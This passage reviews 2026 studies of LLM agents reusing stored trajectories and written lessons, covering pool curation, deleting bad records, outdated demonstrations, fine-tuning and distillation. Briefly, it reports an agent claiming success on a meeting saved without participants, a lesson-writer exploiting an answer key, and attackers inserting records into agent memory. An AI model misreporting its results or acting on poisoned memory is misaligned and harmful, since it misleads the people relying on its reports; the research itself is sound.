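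The tests used three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent's pool started with 100 to 180 records, and the program followed one of four rules for adding more.

| What the program adds | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
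| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run gave worse results than storing none. Checking runs against the known answer worked best for all three agents, while filtering by the language model's approval worked much less well. For driving, the pool the model approved did worse than the original 180 records. These agents produce a single output for most tasks, so the results may not carry over exactly to long trajectories. But they suggest that bootstrapping works on benchmarks partly because benchmarks come with reliable tests, which many real tasks lack.

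To confirm that the stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with correct ones. This helped immediately, and the benefit grew over time when the program had stored every run or relied on the language model, as expected if errors build up. With the strict check, the agent's own records were worse demonstrations than the corrected ones at first, but better after about 2,000 runs. On AppWorld, too, an agent's own trajectories made better demonstrations than a correct one written by hand.

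Deleting records can repair some of the damage. Once the search has returned a record often enough, the program can average the agent's performance on those tasks and delete the record if the average is too low. This average is nearly the same measure as Q. With the strict check, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. The records deleted in the hospital test had looked about as similar to the new tasks as the ones that stayed, but their solutions were less similar, so a search by task description can't identify many of them as bad examples.

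When the language model was the judge, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes also determined which records to delete.

Deleting records that the search rarely returns is safer. It reduced the hospital pool from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

### Lucky successes

Even a strict check normally tests only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. Sarukkai and colleagues note that some of their successful trajectories contain bad decisions and lead to failures when another run copies them. Any method that retries a task until the agent succeeds also gives it more chances to pass by luck.

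*Hippo* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to list the projects on the code-hosting site GitLab that had more than 100 stars and that a user had contributed to. The correct answer was that there were none. The program that wrote lessons from finished runs had access to this answer, and it stored the advice to reply "N/A" if no project had enough stars, but no reliable way to check whether any did. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks. All three had projects to list, but the agent answered "N/A" and failed in all eight attempts at each.

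A later version hid the correct answer from the program and excluded successes that seemed to be luck. The new lesson was to open the agent's list of projects, sort it by stars and check the numbers. The agent then succeeded at the same three tasks in every attempt. The two changes were made together, so their separate effects are unclear. This was a written lesson, not a demonstration, but a stored trajectory could mislead an agent in the same way if it contained a right answer without a sound way of reaching it.

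Demonstrations also help by being copied, so a program can't find the bad ones just by looking for copied actions. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) found that in 41 of 93 failed robot tests, the robot reused stored coordinates for at least a quarter of its movements. On the nut-tightening task, it reused them for more than half of its movements in all six failures, but also in the 14 successes.

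Removing a bad record doesn't remove the runs that copied it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty rule can survive deletion. The rule leads to a faulty run, and a model that later draws lessons from that run writes the same rule again.

In their experiments, a model could write guidance from stored trajectories before each task. With Llama 4 Scout, the success rate on ALFWorld was 54.7% when the program discarded this guidance after the task and 26.7% when it stored the guidance for later tasks. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since stored guidance might also do harm simply by being a poor match for later tasks.

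Recording which demonstrations were in the prompt during each run is a sensible precaution for a pool of trajectories. If a demonstration turns out to be bad, the program can find the runs it may have influenced and retest them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) notes that attackers can also insert records into an agent's memory, so a pool shared by several people needs limits on who can add to it.

### When correct runs go out of date

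A stored trajectory can also become wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with small calendar, task and mail services that change without warning. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". The tool description that the agent receives with its next request includes the new name, but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent reports success.

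Outdated demonstrations can be worse than none. One study tested six models with no earlier experience, with experience from the current version of the service, and with experience from the other version. When the documentation didn't fully explain which values to use, the models succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience.

More experience made the problem worse. When the documentation was complete, agents succeeded 46% of the time after one outdated task of the same kind, and 26% after ten. A search that returns several similar runs from before a change could have the same effect, because they would all show the old method.

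These agents had their earlier tasks in the same conversation, which is close to having whole trajectories in the prompt. The loss was smaller when they retrieved written notes, but it didn't disappear. Adding version numbers to the tool descriptions and announcing the update barely helped. Agents tend to ignore such warnings, so it is probably better to have a program retest the stored runs after an update and delete the ones that no longer work.

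An instruction to check the documentation, placed right next to the request, raised success from 46% to 99% when the documentation was complete, but only from 23% to 25% when it was incomplete. Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mistakes raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as a normal run with current experience.

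Demonstrations can teach agents to check their results. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier run with a hand-written one that included a check of the result, agents copied the check 84% of the time. Their success rate was 88%, even though the example used the outdated method, and fell to 58% when the check was removed from the example. When two stored runs solve the same task, the one that includes a check may therefore be the better demonstration, even if it is a step longer.

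## Comparison with training, written lessons and stronger models

A developer with a pool of successful runs can also use it as training data, or have a language model condense it into short written lessons. A stronger model might not need the pool. Each alternative beats retrieved demonstrations in some tests, and the results depend heavily on how closely the new tasks resemble the stored ones.

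### Training on the same runs

Training changes a model's parameters, so the model keeps what it has learned without examples in the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded runs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and learns from a score, such as whether the run passed.

Gupta and colleagues compared their GPT-4o agent on AppWorld with eleven trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. They took the trained agents' scores from a 2025 paper by Kevin Chen and others. The table shows the GPT-4o agent, the best fine-tuned agent and the best agent trained with reinforcement learning.

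| Agent | Normal test: tasks (%) | Normal test: scenarios (%) | Challenge set: tasks (%) | Challenge set: scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with two retrieved trajectories | 65.8 | 53.6 | 38.7 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on successful runs | 58.3 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |

On the normal test, the GPT-4o agent beat ten of the eleven trained agents and came within nine tasks of the best. On the challenge set, where the pool has no runs with the new apps, three trained agents did better, and the best one led by 29 tasks. But the base models differ, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and model. Separating them would require testing a trained GPT-4o, or an untrained Qwen with demonstrations.

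In their work on self-generated examples, Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their best curated pools and compared it with the same model retrieving from those pools. Fine-tuning did better on ALFWorld (96% against 93%) and Wordcraft (74% against 69%), but worse on InterCode-SQL (79% against 82%). Fine-tuning may have had too little data on InterCode-SQL, which had only 800 training tasks, while the other two had at least 3,500. The fine-tuned agent also needed no demonstrations in its prompt, which makes each step cheaper.

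In their later work with a teacher model and a student model, Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs. The fine-tuned model reached 94% on ALFWorld, which they describe as matching their own method's 96%. However, the 96% includes help from the teacher whenever the student's samples disagreed. With demonstrations alone, the student reached 87%, about nine games fewer than with fine-tuning.

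Sarukkai and colleagues tried to fine-tune agents on AppWorld and failed. The training services broke down on the teacher's runs, and Llama-3.3-70B solved none of the test tasks after training, even though its training error had converged normally. With retrieved demonstrations, the same model solved 32%. They conclude that fine-tuning agents takes careful design and a lot of debugging. Training did work on AppWorld for the Qwen agents, but retrieval was much easier to get working.

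### When the new tasks are of a different kind

ALFWorld's test games belong to the same six types as its training games, which favours fine-tuning. In a harder test, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* divided the task types of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into easy and hard, trained four small open models on the easy types only, and tested them on both. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might then have to heat one.

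Training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. At the start of each run with retrieval, a program chose two whole trajectories by task description. Some models were trained without demonstrations, while others had retrieved trajectories in their prompts throughout training. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | Retrieval, no training | Training, no retrieval | Retrieval added after training | Training with retrieval |
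|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
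| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Training without retrieval generalised poorly to harder tasks. After it, Ministral finished 98.6% of the easy ALFWorld games but only 34.4% of the hard ones. On the hard games, all four models did better with retrieval alone than with training alone, and training with retrieval was best by a wide margin. The researchers think that training with retrieval teaches a model to use demonstrations instead of memorising solutions. Gemma is the clearest example, since it gained almost nothing from demonstrations until it was trained with them.

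The models had not trained on the hard task types, but the pool contained scripted expert runs of them, which the models tested without retrieval could not access. Qwen2.5-7B finished 94.1% of the ALFWorld test games when trained on all six types, and about 87% of the easy and hard games together when trained on the easy types with retrieval. Training on everything may therefore still be better if there is time to retrain. The advantage of retrieval is that an agent can take on a new kind of task as soon as someone adds a few runs of it to the pool.

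The retrieval-trained Ministral agent still did well with only five runs of each hard type, or with imperfect runs by a larger model. Its 61 first attempts at the hard ALFWorld games, made without retrieval, all failed. It did better on a second attempt with those failed runs in the pool, but on ScienceWorld, failed runs made it worse.

The researchers also tested an untrained Ministral with different pools of demonstrations. Without demonstrations, it finished none of the hard ALFWorld games. It finished only 4% to 11% with demonstrations of the easy types, and 65.0% with four trajectories from the full pool. Demonstrations of the wrong task type probably show an agent how to phrase its commands, but not how to complete the task.

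Replacing the four trajectories at every step raised success on the easy games from 63.5% to 70.6% but lowered it on the hard games from 65.0% to 55.7%. The researchers suggest that the agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt after the demonstrations that guided them are gone, which makes the run harder to follow. DICE's gains from reselecting trajectories at every step may therefore not carry over to every model and pool.

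### Moving experience from the prompt into the model

A model can also learn to act as if it had past runs in its prompt. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, call this experience distillation. It works in three stages:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, with its earlier attempts in the prompt.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads a condensed record of all the attempts. At each recorded step, it writes the action it would now choose.
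3. Another copy, the student, learns to choose the same action without seeing the record.

In its basic form, the student's training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(a′ₜ | hₜ)

where a′ₜ is the teacher's action, hₜ is the recorded history up to that step, and θ stands for the student's parameters. The loss falls as the student gives the teacher's actions a higher probability. The environment never carries out these actions, so this stage needs no further runs.

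Gou and colleagues tested the method on 749 software tasks and six text adventure games.

| Version | Software tasks solved (%) | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Experience in the prompt | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the recorded attempts | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4 | 43.8 |

Distillation kept 65% of the gain on software tasks and 93% on the games, and it removed a record that was typically longer than 80,000 tokens from the prompt. Reinforcement learning reached only 17.7% on the software tasks, with 9.6 times as many attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, possibly because the recorded attempts included many mistakes and the model learned to repeat them. The fine-tuning that worked on ALFWorld used only successful runs.

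The 76.4% is much higher than retrieval could normally achieve, because the record in the prompt came from earlier attempts at the same task. A more relevant test used 494 new software tasks, where distillation raised success from 4.6% to 8.8%, about 21 more tasks. Gou and colleagues didn't test whether retrieving records of similar tasks would have helped more.

A pool of past runs is also easier to correct than a trained model. If an app changes, a program can delete the outdated runs, whereas the model would probably need more training.

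### Whole trajectories and written lessons

The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memories into three groups: stored trajectories, corrected versions of single trajectories, and general rules drawn from several. Written lessons belong to the last two. They take up less of the prompt than trajectories, but they may leave out a detail that the agent needs.

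Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, compared retrieving past solutions with retrieving written lessons. They tested the open model Seed-OSS-36B on mathematics problems, WebShop purchases and software issues from SWE-bench. The model first attempted each training problem several times. For every new problem, a program then retrieved the most similar training problems, along with either a successful solution to each or a lesson the model had written about it.

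Complete solutions and written lessons were both clearly better than no experience. Solutions were slightly better for mathematics, but lessons were better for shopping and software. Shen and colleagues point out that agent trajectories contain long observations and much irrelevant detail, which a lesson can leave out.

Lessons also needed fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance. As the program retrieved more entries, performance sometimes fell with trajectories once the prompt became very long, but was more stable with lessons.

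The comparison somewhat favours lessons, because the model wrote each lesson after seeing all its attempts at a problem and their scores, while the trajectory version showed only one success. Some of their advantage may come from this extra information. The experiment also didn't include snippets, which are another way to leave out irrelevant steps.

To explain why good context makes runs shorter, Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the expected length of the model's output:

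expected length ≤ (H − I) / h

H is the uncertainty about the output before the model sees the context, I is how much the context reduces it, and h is the minimum average uncertainty per token. If H is 600 bits and h is 0.5 bits, the limit is 1,200 tokens without context and 800 with context that removes 200 bits. In the paper's tests, output length rose closely with estimated uncertainty. But the formula doesn't measure whether the output is correct, so a plausible example that makes an agent confident in the wrong action would also lower the limit.

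The most similar lessons weren't always the most useful. Grouping similar lessons and keeping one from each group made the retrieved lessons less similar to the new task but improved results at moderate pool sizes. Set selection is based on much the same reasoning.

### Combining lessons with trajectories

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, combined the two in a method called TQG-Exp. It starts by judging how well a run went, beyond whether it succeeded. Each run gets a loss:

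loss = (1 − success) + (1 − quality)

Success is 1 or 0. Quality is exp(−penalties), with penalties for unusual length, invalid actions, repeated actions and early errors. A successful run of normal length with no errors has a loss of 0. Suppose another successful run takes ten steps and makes one invalid action, at step 4. The penalties are 0.1 for the share of invalid actions and 0.6 for the early error, so the quality is exp(−0.7) = 0.50 and the loss is 0.50. A failed run has a loss of at least 1.

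During training, the agent attempts each task with and without retrieved lessons. If the loss is lower with the lessons, the program raises their usefulness scores. The Q score for trajectories doesn't use such a comparison. For a new task, the program ranks lessons by a mixture of text similarity and usefulness. It also retrieves successful trajectories from similar tasks.

The comparison included ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, and MemRL, which stores whole trajectories and learns which ones help. The table shows the average percent success rate over three runs. The ALFWorld games are set in unfamiliar rooms.

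| Benchmark and model | No experience | Lessons (ReasoningBank) | Trajectories (MemRL) | Both (TQG-Exp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.9 | 75.4 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-Flash | 70.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.3 | 39.7 | 73.7 | 79.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5-Flash | 51.7 | 49.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.0 | 48.3 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
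| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-Flash | 42.0 | 46.7 | 57.7 | 77.7 |

Whole trajectories beat ReasoningBank's lessons in every comparison. The margin was more than 25 points on WebShop, where Shen and colleagues found that lessons worked better. The studies used different models and methods, but the quality of the lessons probably matters most. When Zhang and colleagues removed the trajectories from TQG-Exp, its lessons alone scored 89.8% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek and 86.3% with Qwen, about the same as MemRL's trajectories. Including the trajectories added 1.0 point with DeepSeek and 2.7 with Qwen.

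Writing good lessons may also require a strong model. AutoManual, a method that writes an instruction manual for its agent, scored 91% on ALFWorld with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini together, but only 72% with GPT-4o-mini alone. Sarukkai and colleagues, who report this comparison, got 84% from GPT-4o-mini with trajectories from 100 training tasks. AutoManual used only 36 tasks, though it also had observations and actions designed for the game. A weak model can evidently produce useful trajectories because the environment checks whether they worked, while a lesson can't be checked in the same way until another run has used it.

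The scores used to rank lessons can also lower performance. With DeepSeek and no trajectories, ranking lessons by similarity alone gave 83.1% on ALFWorld. Adding usefulness scores based only on success lowered this to 79.4%, while scores based on the full loss raised it to 89.8%.

TQG-Exp also used far fewer tokens than MemRL. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek, an average run took 27,900 tokens without experience, 125,300 with MemRL and 48,800 with TQG-Exp, although MemRL and TQG-Exp both needed about 12 steps. Prompt caching could narrow this gap, since TQG-Exp looks up some of its lessons again at every step. Building its pool takes more computation, because each training task requires several runs with lessons and several without.

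### Buying a stronger model instead

Improving the pool of demonstrations can raise success about as much as using a stronger model. On ALFWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues raised success from 73% to 88% by switching the agent from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, about as much as the smaller model gained from collecting its own trajectories. Without those trajectories, GPT-4o-mini needed two or three attempts per game to match its success rate from one attempt with them. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded.

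Sarukkai and colleagues later found the same with a newer pair of models. GPT-4.1 without demonstrations solved 75% of ALFWorld games and 51% of AppWorld tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, with demonstrations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 87% and 55% at less than half the cost, based on prices without caching. However, Sonnet 4.5 solved about 83% of the AppWorld tasks without demonstrations, so on this harder benchmark the demonstrations closed only about half of the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and Sonnet 4.5.

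The trajectories don't have to come from the model that uses them. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's trajectories also helped GPT-4o-mini, and Sonnet's trajectories nearly tripled Llama-3.3-70B's success rate on AppWorld. A developer can therefore keep the same pool of trajectories when changing models, but must repeat fine-tuning for each new one.

Strong models can also gain from their own runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 89% to 94%, cutting its failures by nearly half. Sarukkai and colleagues suggest that the trajectories show a model how the environment behaves, which even a capable model can't know in advance.

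### How much room current models leave

How much demonstrations can still add depends on the benchmark as well as the model. They can add little on AppWorld, because GPT-5.5 already solves about nine tasks in ten in a plain ReAct loop. But on ALFWorld, the two inexpensive 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed more than a quarter of the games when given no experience, and adding trajectories or lessons removed at least half of those failures.

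Examples can help even models that reason at length before answering. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, complete solutions given as examples made Seed-OSS-36B more accurate at mathematics and shortened its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also gained from retrieval on the harder cooking tasks in the scene-graph experiments. On the easier ones, where it already did well, it scored slightly lower with retrieval, but the difference is too small to show that examples hurt.

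In the robot study, a written record of a successful episode also helped a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, drop fewer objects and have fewer collisions. Robot control depends on physical details that a model can't work out from the instructions alone, so this result is weak evidence about office or web tasks, where the documentation may already contain most of what a strong model needs.
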